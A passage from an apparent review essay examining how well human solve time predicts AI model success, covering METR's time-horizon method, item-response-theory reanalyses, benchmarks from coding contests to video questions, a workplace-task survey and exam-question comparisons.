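The time people spend reading instructions may be one reason. At around one minute, the tasks switch from single questions to ones that involve operating a computer, which probably accounts for some of the rise in difficulty just before the flat stretch. The clearest evidence that longer tasks of the same kind are harder for models therefore comes from tasks above half an hour, which span about six doublings in length.

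The flat stretch distorts comparisons between models. A model's time horizon is the solve time at which the curve reaches the model's ability. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the time horizon. For example, if difficulty rises by only half a unit between 2 and 30 minutes, on a scale where one unit is on average one doubling of solve time, a model that gained half a unit of ability could go from a time horizon of 2 minutes to one of 30 minutes. At a slope of 0.6 per unit, its success rate on a task it used to solve half the time would rise only to 57%. Elsewhere on the curve, the same gain would lengthen the time horizon by about a third.

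Nguyen and Fithian regard progress from 3 to 30 minutes as much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates for the models most affected differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

The proxy inference has the same problem. If a proxy takes people three minutes and the real step takes 24, an evaluator can learn almost nothing from the eightfold gap about which is harder for a model. The same ratio between a 30-minute proxy and a four-hour step is much more informative.

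### Two ways to plot the link

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots alongside any set of time horizons. One shows each task's estimated difficulty against its solve time, with a fitted curve and a band for the spread of tasks around it. Solve times keep their original units, while difficulty, whose scale is arbitrary, is measured in standard deviations. A dashed reference line rises by 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log solve time. That slope corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, at which solve time would account for half the variance in difficulty and put about three quarters of random pairs of tasks in the right order. Nguyen and Fithian count solve time as a useful predictor where the fitted curve is at least as steep as this line. METR's tasks meet this standard overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes.

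The points on this plot probably lie closer to the curve than the true difficulties do. Each estimate starts at the difficulty predicted from the task's solve time and is then adjusted to fit the models' results. When nearly every model passes a task, or nearly every one fails it, the results provide little information about its exact difficulty, so the estimate stays near the curve. But this doesn't seem to have created the relation between solve time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the difficulties without using solve time and fitted the curve afterwards, and the predictions were almost as good.

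The other plot shows how success has changed over successive model releases at seven solve times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, each about four times the one before. If solve time is a good predictor, the seven lines should be well apart, because each model does much better on shorter tasks. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost touch. A straight-line fit would not show this, because it spaces the lines evenly regardless of the data.

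### Why ability scores match METR's time horizons

The same calculation gives each model's ability score, with no conversion into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched these scores to fit the logarithms of METR's published time horizons, and the match was almost perfect, with an R-squared of 0.996. Their own time horizons, which unlike the scores use the flexible curve, are visibly further from METR's.

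Under METR's straight-line method, the logarithm of a model's time horizon equals its ability divided by the slope. Ability depends on results across all 228 tasks, whose solve times span nearly 17 doublings. The flat stretch covers only about four of these doublings, so ignoring it barely changes the ability estimates. METR's time horizons therefore track ability well, even where they are wrong as estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

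The scores would not have matched this well if the relation between solve time and difficulty were far from a straight line, so the match supports the overall trend. It is weak evidence about individual tasks, because scores that pool hundreds of results can agree closely even when single tasks scatter widely around the line.

### Predicting human time from model results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, run the inference in the opposite direction. They estimate difficulty from model results alone and use it to predict how long a task would take a person. If this works on tasks from other benchmarks, the link isn't peculiar to METR's tasks. They combined results from five sources:

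| Source | Tasks | Human times available |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 170 software tasks | Measured or estimated for each task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 issues from open-source software | Annotators' estimates in four bands |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag challenges that at least one model solved | Time of the first human solution |
| MLE-bench | 38 machine learning competitions, each with three pass marks | None used |
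| GDPval | Work tasks from 44 occupations | None used |

Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter version of item response theory, which gives each task a discrimination as well as a difficulty. On METR's tasks, a straight line fitted between difficulty and the logarithm of human solve time had an R-squared of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Kwa and colleagues had found about the same R-squared using plain average success rates, so a more careful estimate of difficulty barely changes the strength of the link. Both analyses pool single questions with tasks that involve operating a computer.

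An R-squared of 0.81 still leaves large errors for individual tasks. If the solve times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, the typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 4. By METR's estimates, mistakes in the human times would account for roughly 30% of the error variance for a task that one person completed, and about half for a task with only an estimated time. The rest reflects differences between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for models.

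#### Tests on other benchmarks

On SWE-bench Verified, the median predicted time rose with each of the annotators' time bands. The predictions fitted the bands much better than estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. This suggests that the order of difficulty carries over to another set of software tasks.

The absolute times are less certain. The annotators imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors four tasks that the annotators had put in the under-15-minute band, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The predictions come from a scale based on people new to each task, so they should match the contractors' times. Predictions that fall in the annotators' lowest band may therefore be too short. Four tasks are too few to settle this, but they show that a prediction can agree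 with the bands and still be inaccurate.

On Cybench, the R-squared was 0.45, equivalent to a correlation of 0.67, and 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. An R-squared this low with mostly small errors means that either the tasks cover a narrow range of times or the few misses are very large.

Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model solved. They had a good statistical reason, because universal failure shows that a task is too hard for the best model but not by how much. But safety evaluators care most about these tasks. The test shows that human time and difficulty for models are related among challenges that current models can solve, but it doesn't show whether the challenges they can't solve would have taken people longer.

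The results on MLE-bench are plausible but are a weak test of the method. It predicts short times for submitting a valid entry and mostly 4 to 64 hours for winning a medal. Every medal winner has also submitted a valid entry, so the method had to rate medals as harder.

The most common predicted human times for GDPval tasks are about 4 to 15 minutes, which seems very short for work that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed to reflect their own jobs. Lenient grading may be partly responsible. A language model graded the work without seeing an expert's answer, and a score of 4 out of 5, which allows minor mistakes, counted as success. Making a task easier to pass lowers its estimated difficulty and therefore its predicted human time. Models may also be better at this kind of work, relative to people, than at software tasks of the same length. It is hard to distinguish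 these explanations without measured human times.

#### How the benchmarks are connected

Item response theory relies on models that have taken more than one benchmark to put different benchmarks on one scale. Only six models have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. No model has results on METR's tasks and either MLE-bench or GDPval, so those two are linked to METR's tasks only indirectly, through models that also took other benchmarks. If the six shared models were better at SWE-bench issues than their general ability would predict, the method would underestimate the human times for all of SWE-bench Verified, and the error could spread to the other benchmarks.

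About half of the possible model-task pairs have no result. To check whether this matters, Liu and colleagues deleted more results at random. Even with 70% deleted, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few particular results. But the real gaps are not random. Most models are missing entire benchmarks, so the check doesn't show that the connections between benchmarks are sound.

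Liu and colleagues also find that time horizons double about every six months. This result is only partly independent of METR's trend, although they present it as independent support. Their predictions use METR's human times to set the scale, and their theoretical argument for a linear relationship between difficulty and log time starts from METR's finding that time horizons grow exponentially.

### Long tasks and single difficulty scores

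None of METR's tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the nearly straight relation should continue beyond that point. The curve could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect this. Some of the task lengths predicted for MLE-bench are already twice that of the longest task used to set the scale. A real attack that takes a team several weeks is even further outside that range.

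One difficulty score per task may also not be enough. Liu and colleagues estimate a typical discrimination of 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval's. If a METR task and a GDPval task had the same difficulty score, a model with ability half a unit above that score would succeed 88% of the time on the METR task and 63% on the GDPval task. A model half a unit below it would succeed 12% and 37% of the time, so which task is harder depends on the model.

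Nguyen and Fithian give every task the same discrimination and don't test whether separate ability scores, for instance for security and machine learning, would predict better than one. They list this among the questions that anyone using time horizons should ask, but assume in their own analysis that one score is enough. Their allowance for agreement between runs of the same model on the same task suggests that it isn't, because the allowance covers differences that one ability score per model and one difficulty score per task leave out.

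*Agent psychometrics* (2026) adds features of the task materials to item response theory to predict success on coding tasks. It also treats the language model and its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, as separate influences on the result. Its predictions are useful for tasks that the method has not seen and for new combinations of model and scaffold. Failure on a proxy task may therefore reflect a poor scaffold or a tool that the model handles badly. If the real step doesn't depend on that scaffold or tool, the model could succeed at it even though it takes people much longer than the proxy.

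## Other benchmarks with human times, from coding contests to video questions

Most of the evidence so far comes from METR's own software tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time horizon calculation to nine existing benchmarks, in areas from science questions to self-driving cars. METR mostly combined published scores with whatever human task times it could find or guess. The model results are from early 2025 or earlier.

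### Where the human times came from

Few benchmarks publish human times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks for AI agents and found only one, GAIA, with clear times for each difficulty level. METR had to use a different source for almost every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Issues from open-source software | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
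| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard, from one researcher's memory of similar problems |
| MATH | Maths contest problems in five levels | The same researcher's attempts at 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Practice papers for a US maths contest | A guess at how contestants should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Average of two experts' times |
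| OSWorld | Jobs on a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Jobs on websites | Recordings of people doing the jobs |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Road trips | Distance divided by an assumed speed |

Liu and colleagues object that such times depend on rules of thumb made up for each benchmark. Thomas Kwa of METR supplied the times for LiveCodeBench, MATH and mock AIME from personal experience. The slope stays the same if Kwa is simply faster than most people, but it changes if the ratio between the times for hard and easy tasks is wrong.

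On some benchmarks, METR also accounted for human failures, which its original study left out. It estimated the total time people would spend if they tried a task one after another until somebody succeeded. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, this is the solve time divided by the solve rate. On OSWorld, where people succeeded 72% of the time, the correction multiplies every task's time estimate by about 1.4.

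On mock AIME, the correction for solve rate matters more than the solve time itself. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and that a strong contestant gets the first question right 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. If the solve times in between rise evenly on a logarithmic scale, the corrected time is about 5 minutes for the first question and about 4 hours for the last. Solve time accounts for a factor of 5 in this nearly fiftyfold range, and solve rate accounts for a factor of almost 10.

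### The slope and its cut-off

METR used the same S-shaped curve as before, with an allowance for guessing:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The new term, c, is the chance of guessing right, such as 1/4 on a question with four options. The original study had a result for every model on every task, but most leaderboards publish only averages. Where a benchmark had separate scores for subsets, such as easy, medium and hard problems, METR chose the values of h and β that made those scores most probable.

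When only an overall score is available, many combinations of h and β fit it equally well, so METR set β to 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and solved for h. This method assumes that success is linked to human time, so the resulting time horizon is not evidence of that link. METR lists results for individual tasks on OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and the robotics benchmark RLBench first among the data it would like to have.

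METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models on it had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.8 at a slope of 0.6. Small changes in the score then change the time horizon too much. If a model improves from 50% to 55% on tasks of a given length, its time horizon grows by about a quarter at a slope of 0.6, by about three quarters at 0.25, and to 16 times its original length at 0.05.

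METR describes the slope as a measure of how closely success and task length correlate. But a slope fitted to subset averages doesn't show the scatter within each subset, and the proxy inference also depends on that scatter.

A weak slope is also ambiguous. Human effort may not predict success on those tasks, or the number used to represent effort may measure it poorly.

### Coding and maths contests

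The link between human time and model success was strongest on LiveCodeBench. METR estimated that hard problems take people 5 times as long as easy ones, which implies a slope of about 1.4 per doubling of human time. If hard problems really take 25 times as long, the slope is about 0.7, so the guessed times could account for much of the steepness. METR calculates that hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long for the slope to be as low as on its software tasks. It suspects that hard contest problems are harder in ways other than being longer.

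Mock AIME also showed a link, and on both benchmarks the slope was about the same for weak and strong models. But METR estimated the AIME times from each question's position in the exam, so the result shows only that models do worse on later questions, which the exam's writers meant to be harder. *RIDE* (2025) also found plenty of scatter in contest maths, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and models' accuracy.

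### The same human time in different domains

Human effort most clearly fails to predict model success when the tasks being compared come from different domains. In early 2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, maths contests and coding. Their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where the model has to operate a computer or a website as a person would. With a slope of 0.6 and a 50-fold gap, a model that succeeds half the time on a desktop task would succeed about 97% of the time on a coding task that takes people equally long.

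The cause may be inaccurate mouse clicks. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found them in more than 75%, often after the model had planned the right steps. People click almost without noticing, so clicking adds almost nothing to their solve time. Bad clicks may not explain the poor results on WebArena, though, where models can read a page's structure as text. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because METR had to assume the slope for OSWorld. But even if the gap is only 10 times, a model's failure at a two-minute desktop task would be poor evidence that it would fail at an hour of coding.

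### GPQA Diamond and saturation

GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the benchmark's makers kept only the questions that both expert checkers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. The experts' solve rate is therefore the same for every question, and their times cover a narrow range. The slopes METR fitted to those times are noisy. Success seemed to fall steeply as expert time rose for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored poorly, but the link was weak for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

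Models have since saturated the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats it as the typical example of a saturated science test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which no longer adds new models, had a top score of 95.45% in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which means about seven wrong answers.

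Seven wrong answers are too few to measure a slope. Suppose a benchmark has four groups of 50 questions, each group takes experts twice as long as the one before, and the true slope is 0.6. Ignoring guesses, a model that scores 50% would get about 36, 29, 21 and 14 questions right in the four groups, and the decline would be obvious. A model that scores 96% would get roughly one, one, two and four questions wrong. If two of the errors in the last group had fallen in the first group instead, the decline would disappear.

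Faulty questions make this worse. A strong model will fail a question with a wrong answer key, even if an expert can answer it quickly. Such failures pull the fitted slope towards zero, and they become a larger share of all failures as models improve.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for faulty questions in seven benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to give the listed answer to a hard question when that answer is correct, but often less likely to give a listed answer that is wrong. Across all the benchmarks, 81% of the questions the method flagged had wrong or debatable listed answers, compared with 3% of the rest, as judged mainly by GPT-5.4. But when even the best models rarely give the listed answer, that answer may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous,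 or it may be too hard for them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which for GPQA Diamond, where checking the listed answers takes expert knowledge, and they counted all of them as correct when they scored their method.

Expert time may therefore no longer predict which questions strong models fail, or it may still predict the real failures while faulty questions and chance hide the pattern. METR suggested using item response theory to check whether faulty labels explain the low slope of OpenAI's o3-mini. Either way, the few questions that a model still fails on a saturated benchmark are bad proxies, because they are more likely than the others to be faulty or peculiar.

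### Video length

METR had no human times for Video-MME, which asks 2,700 four-option questions about 900 videos, so it used video length instead. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that every model tested did worse on longer videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions correctly on short videos (81 seconds on average), 74.3% on medium ones and 67.4% on long ones (41 minutes on average). METR nevertheless judged the link between video length and success too weak to use. The decline is small for a thirtyfold increase in length. After an allowance for guessing, the slope is about 0.18 per doubling of length, and 11 of the 13 models fall below METR's cut-off.

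These scores also show how unstable a time horizon is when the slope is this shallow. METR extrapolates that Gemini 1.5 Pro's score would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. The formula that allows for guessing instead puts the time horizon at a score of 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The same trend reaches that score at about two hours.

METR found similar results on other video benchmarks. On LongVideoBench, GPT-4o's score was only 10 points lower on the longest videos, which last up to an hour, than on the shortest, which last a few seconds. Later data show an even weaker link between video length and accuracy. The baseline model in *HIMMEL* (2026) scored about 61% on Video-MME's short and medium videos and 62% on the long ones. In *OVO-S-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged the accuracy of 38 models on each of about 1,700 questions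 about the layout of places in a video. Among questions of the same level, this average had a rank correlation of 0.06 with the amount of video before the question, so questions that came after more video were very slightly easier. The kind of question mattered more. Questions that require a mental map of the whole area were the hardest for 32 of the 38 models, and also for people who had to answer from memory after watching the video.

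Video length can matter when the answer depends on a brief event. In *Moment-Video* (2026), average accuracy was 22% on videos of 10 to 20 seconds and 4% on videos longer than three minutes. In *DataVista* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 68% on shorter videos and 59% on those over nine minutes, but subtitles closed most of the gap. In *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models* (2026), a search system using GPT-6 Luna scored 24% on videos averaging 24 hours but 39% on videos averaging 106 hours. These sets of videos may differ in content as well as length.

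The slopes are flat partly because many models receive a fixed number of frames, such as 384 for GPT-4o on Video-MME. A longer video gives such a model no more to process, but it leaves wider gaps between frames, so the model can miss a brief event. People with a video player can skip to the relevant part, so they can probably answer much faster than the length of the video suggests. The flat slopes therefore show that video length is a poor measure of human effort, but they leave open whether human effort predicts success, because nobody had timed people on the questions.

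METR tried to get closer to human effort with *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions about videos of 10 to 80 minutes. For each question, annotators marked the segments that contain the answer, which last 19 seconds on average. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on 3,000 questions fell by 0.87 percentage points per doubling of the marked length, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.06 points to a rise of 0.32. Even a fall of 2.06 points corresponds to a slope of only about 0.1 in log-odds. However, this result comes from a single small model, and Chen and colleagues had removed questions that small models could answer from a few frames, which may have weakened the link between marked length and success.

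Irrelevant footage doesn't explain the shallow slope on Video-MME either. Fu and colleagues measured how much footage a person needs to see to confirm an answer. The median was 26 seconds for short videos and about 15 minutes for long ones, so the necessary footage grew about in proportion to video length. These figures aren't solve times, because they leave out the time a person spends finding the footage and thinking about it.

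METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't require more steps. A question about an hour-long film may need only two facts from it. For a similar reason, METR doesn't count a search through ten million words as a long task. In driving, by contrast, every extra minute is another chance to fail. If a car has an 80% chance of going half an hour without the driver taking over, and the risk is constant, its chance of going an hour is 64%.

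Results from *InteractiveWorld* (2026) fit this explanation. The paper tested eight models on 120 tasks and measured each task's length by a reference solution. Within the same family of tasks, the success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest (95% confidence interval: 29 to 58 points). Short videos can be hard for models too. On *Video-MME-v2* (2026), where the videos average ten minutes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49 and human experts 91 under a scoring rule that rewards answering several related questions correctly.

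### Task price

A job's price was no better as a predictor of success. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, priced at up to $32,000. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own software tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

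A price also depends on the client's budget and urgency, so an expensive job need not be a long one. Hours weren't recorded for these jobs, so we can't tell whether solve time would have predicted o1's success. On SWE-bench Verified, models do worse on tasks that annotators estimated would take longer, which suggests that price, rather than human effort, is the poor predictor.

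## Workplace tasks judged by experienced workers

Asking workers how long each of their tasks takes measures human effort more directly than price or video length does. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, did this for thousands of tasks across the US economy and found that models do only slightly worse on longer tasks.

### How the survey worked

The researchers, most of them at the MIT FutureTech group, started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 18,786 work tasks. They kept the 63% of tasks on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a text-only language model could save a worker more than 10% of their time. They then used GPT-5 to write six short scenarios for each task and to check that each scenario covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only a text answer and contained all the necessary information. One scenario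 calls for three handwritten restaurant bills, with happy-hour discounts and a gift card, because the till system has crashed, and another for a nine-month leadership programme for a factory's junior staff.

The 41 models in the study came out between June 2023 and August 2025 and range from small open models to GPT-5. Each answer could be at most 700 words.

The raters were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, then rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. The scale runs from 1 to 9 and reflects how a manager would see the answer. A rating of 1 means the work has to be redone from scratch, 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing, 7 means it is just good enough to use without edits, 8 means average quality,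 and 9 means superior quality. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success.

Workers estimated how long each scenario would take a person, almost always after reading the models' answers. Nobody timed the workers, so these durations are difficulty ratings expressed in hours. The median estimate is 2 hours 45 minutes, and 80% of the estimates are between half an hour and 25 hours.

The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks or implausible durations. By July 2026 they had 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks.

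### How much success falls with duration

Models succeeded 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in duration lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which at a success rate of 60% is a fall of about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted curves give these success rates:

| Models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 59% | 52% |
| Up to 100 billion parameters | 60% | 55% | 49% |
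| Over 100 billion parameters | 70% | 62% | 55% |
| Released before 2025 | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| Released in 2025 | 68% | 62% | 56% |

Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), have success rates that fall faster with task length than those of smaller models. Their slope is 0.32 per tenfold increase in length, against 0.23, so their lead shrinks by about 40% between half-hour tasks and 50-hour tasks. Newer models beat older ones by 8 to 10 points at every length, with almost the same slope. The paper's title refers to this pattern. Because the slope is shallow, success rises gradually on tasks of all lengths, like a tide. If it were steep, progress would be like a crashing wave, with tasks of a given length going quickly from near-certain failure to near-certain success.

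With a slope this shallow, an evaluator can learn little from task length about whether a model will succeed. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, the curve predicts 53% on tasks ten times as long and 47% on tasks a hundred times as long. A model's failure on a one-hour task is therefore little reason to expect it to fail a particular 100-hour task.

Averaging makes the link between task duration and model success look stronger here too. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into 10 bins by duration and fitted a line to the bins' average success rates, R-squared was 0.91. With 100 bins, it was 0.37. For individual ratings, the pseudo-R-squared, a rough counterpart for pass-or-fail outcomes, was only about 0.005. It would be low even if duration predicted success well, because single passes and failures vary a lot by chance.

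The field of work matters more than task duration. In an earlier sample of about 17,000 ratings across 22 job families, success rates ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair. That gap is about four times the effect of a tenfold increase in duration.

The slopes vary between job families too. A tenfold increase lowered the log-odds by 0.93 in personal care and service, 0.45 in architecture and engineering, and 0.31 in management. Only six of the 22 slopes were distinguishable from zero, but some families had few ratings, with 40 in farming, fishing and forestry. If the slopes stayed the same, about ten would still be indistinguishable from zero in the larger sample. Those families could still have modest slopes. In food preparation, for instance, the estimate is 0.01, but its margin of error includes the average slope for all jobs.

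### The slope on METR's scale

METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase (3.3 doublings), is roughly seven times as steep as the workplace slope of 0.08 per doubling. Only personal care, at 0.28, would exceed the cut-off of 0.25 that METR applied to other benchmarks.

Mertens and colleagues find a smaller gap. They refitted METR's data and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times the slope in their own workplace data. Their gap is probably smaller because they fitted one curve to all of METR's models together. Those models range from very weak to very strong, and a single curve through such a mixture is flatter than the curve for any one model. The workplace slope also comes from pooled models, but it hardly changes when the regression allows for differences between them. Seven is therefore probably the better ratio for a single model, and four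 for pooled data.

Neither METR's very short tasks nor its focus on software explains the gap. The survey has nothing as easy as the METR tasks that take only a few seconds, but when Mertens and colleagues removed METR's shortest tasks, the slope only fell from 1.08 to 0.99. In computer and mathematical jobs, the closest match to METR's software tasks, the workplace slope was 0.25, about the same as in the survey as a whole.

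The shallow slope also makes time horizons from the survey hard to interpret. The best models of mid-2024 had a time horizon of about three hours on workplace tasks, compared with 8 to 15 minutes on METR's tasks. Raising the pass mark from 7 (the bare minimum) to 8 (average quality) cuts the three hours to nine minutes.

### Errors in the reported durations

Random errors in the reported durations flatten the slope. To a first approximation, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of the variation in reported durations that is real. For errors alone to reduce a slope of 2.0 to 0.27, only about a seventh of that variation could be real. The middle 80% of reported durations span a factor of 50, but the true durations would then span a factor of only about four. That is implausibly narrow for a list that includes both restaurant bills and leadership programmes.

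Mertens and colleagues tested this explanation with a simulation. They added random errors to the durations and checked how large the errors had to be to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27. The median error had to be a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large. However, they treated the reported durations as correct, even though these already contain errors. If part of the reported spread is error, a median error of about a factor of 2.4 is enough to reduce the slope by the same amount.

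That isn't so implausible. When METR's researchers estimated task lengths, their median error was about a factor of 2. If the survey had errors of that size, about half of the reported variation would be real, and correcting for the errors would roughly double the slope, to 0.5 per tenfold increase. The workers' errors could be larger or smaller, because they know their own jobs but were judging an invented scenario they had just read.

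Comparing only tasks within the same occupation lowered the slope from about 0.24 to 0.17, which fits this explanation. Tasks within an occupation probably differ less in true duration, so errors make up a larger share of the variation. The link could also be weaker within occupations. Timing workers on a few hundred of the scenarios would show how large the errors are.

### Subjective grades

A program grades METR's tasks, while in the survey one worker judges each answer. Random grading mistakes also flatten the slope, because they add failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones.

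Only one person rated each set of answers in the survey, so it can't show how often two workers would agree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with similar work, had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, and pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time. If graders err independently and equally often, that means each is wrong about 18% of the time. With that error rate in the survey, the true slope would be about 0.44 instead of 0.27. Correcting for errors in duration as well would raise it to about 0.8, which is close to the 1.08 from the refit of METR's data but well below the 2.0 typical of METR's individual models. Both error rates come from other studies with other people, so the calculation shows only that ordinary amounts of noise could explain a large part of the gap.

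Mertens and colleagues checked for careless or lenient grading. Workers who passed every attention check produced the same slope as those who failed one. Stricter pass marks didn't make the slope steeper either. In the earlier sample, it was 0.31 for a rating of 7 or more, 0.30 for 8 or more and 0.23 for a 9. They also found a problem with the first part of the survey, where the answers appeared in a fixed order. The slope was lower in the later part, where the order was random (0.24, compared with 0.36).

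None of these checks would detect raters who become less strict as tasks get longer. If raters miss a larger share of the mistakes in long tasks, models will seem to do better on those tasks than they really do. One model charged two groups of diners $6 each, instead of $3, for half a plate of calamari, and the worker who rated the bill noticed factual errors. A flaw in a leadership programme, though, might not show until months after the programme began.

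In a report on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) used Claude instead of human graders to read anonymised conversations from November 2025 and estimate both whether Claude had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. Estimated success fell as estimated human time rose. This supports the direction of the link in real use, but the two measures aren't independent, because misreading a conversation can distort both estimates. People also choose what to ask Claude, and they may not bother with long tasks that they expect it to fail.

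### Screening for tasks that suit language models

Screening by GPT-4 may have removed the long tasks that models would fail. The survey left out the group of tasks with the smallest time savings, and GPT-4 was instructed to put in that group any work that depends on physical skill, meeting people or knowledge that is hard to put into words. If long tasks depend on such things more often than short ones do, the long tasks that remained are unusually easy for models, given their length.

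The scenarios also include every fact the model needs. In a real job, much of a week-long task may be finding out what the client wants or which figures to trust. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions left out context. Supplying the context probably helps most on long tasks, which would flatten the slope further.

METR's choice of tasks may instead make its slope steeper. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, and this steepens the slope if such tasks are more common among its long tasks than its short ones.

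Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to tasks that passed the screen, but they don't test whether the screen changes the slope. Their data would allow a partial test, because GPT-4 sorted the tasks into bands by expected time savings, from just over 10% to more than 75%. A steeper slope among tasks with small expected savings would suggest that the slope is steeper still among the tasks the screen excluded.

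### Long tasks with short answers

Another possibility is that the longer workplace tasks don't contain many more interdependent steps than the shorter ones. On a METR task, a mistake in the second hour can ruin everything after it. In the survey, the model writes one answer of up to 700 words, whether the task would take a person five minutes or a week. A training specialist might spend the week needed for the leadership programme on meetings, budget checks and several drafts, none of which the model has to do. The model only has to describe the programme, and a few weak paragraphs needn't spoil the rest.

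Mertens and colleagues express this idea mathematically. They assume that a model succeeds at a task only if it gets through a number of critical steps without a fatal mistake, and that this number grows as the task's duration to the power γ. If the number of steps a model can manage varies from task to task with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale, the slope is γ/σ. If σ is the same in both studies and γ is 1 for METR's tasks, the workplace slope implies a γ of about 0.13, so a workplace task ten times as long would have only about 1.4 times as many critical steps.

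However, the same slope could come from a large σ, and the survey doesn't measure either quantity separately. The authors present the formula as one possible interpretation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that a curve fitted across different tasks mixes the way failures build up during a task with the differences between tasks, and that repeated runs are needed to separate the two. The survey can't separate them because its five answers to each scenario each come from a different model. A more direct test would have models produce the slides, schedules and programmes in full, with the research behind them, and check whether the slope became steeper.

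## Exam questions compared with student results and grade labels

Exams give firmer evidence of how hard a task is for people than the workers' estimates in the workplace survey, because they record how many of the hundreds or thousands of test takers solved each question. Questions that students often get wrong are also somewhat harder for models, but the link is much weaker than on METR's software tasks. Most of the correlations are between 0.1 and 0.4, where a positive value means that questions that are harder for people tend to be harder for models.

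### Confidence and correctness

When a model answers nearly every exam question correctly, researchers can measure how confident it is in the right answer instead of counting its failures. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) did this for 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used 549 questions in reading, US history and economics from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests US pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Another 504 came from Cambridge reading exams for learners of English, from level B1 (intermediate) to C2 (most advanced).

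The prompt asked for a single letter, A to D. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text before it writes anything, so the researchers took the probabilities of the four letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. Because models tend to favour certain answer positions, the researchers asked each question four times, with every option appearing once in every position, and averaged the results. Large models put almost all the probability on one option, so the researchers flattened the probabilities to match the spread of the students' answers as closely as possible. They then correlated the probability of the right answer with the solve rate.

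The link was strongest on the B1 reading questions, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On the US tests, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history, and they varied a lot from grade to grade. When the researchers used item response theory to compare the models with an average student, some models were more confident on the harder fourth-grade history questions than on the easier ones. Neither a model's size nor its developer made a clear difference. The models were much more similar to one another than to the students.

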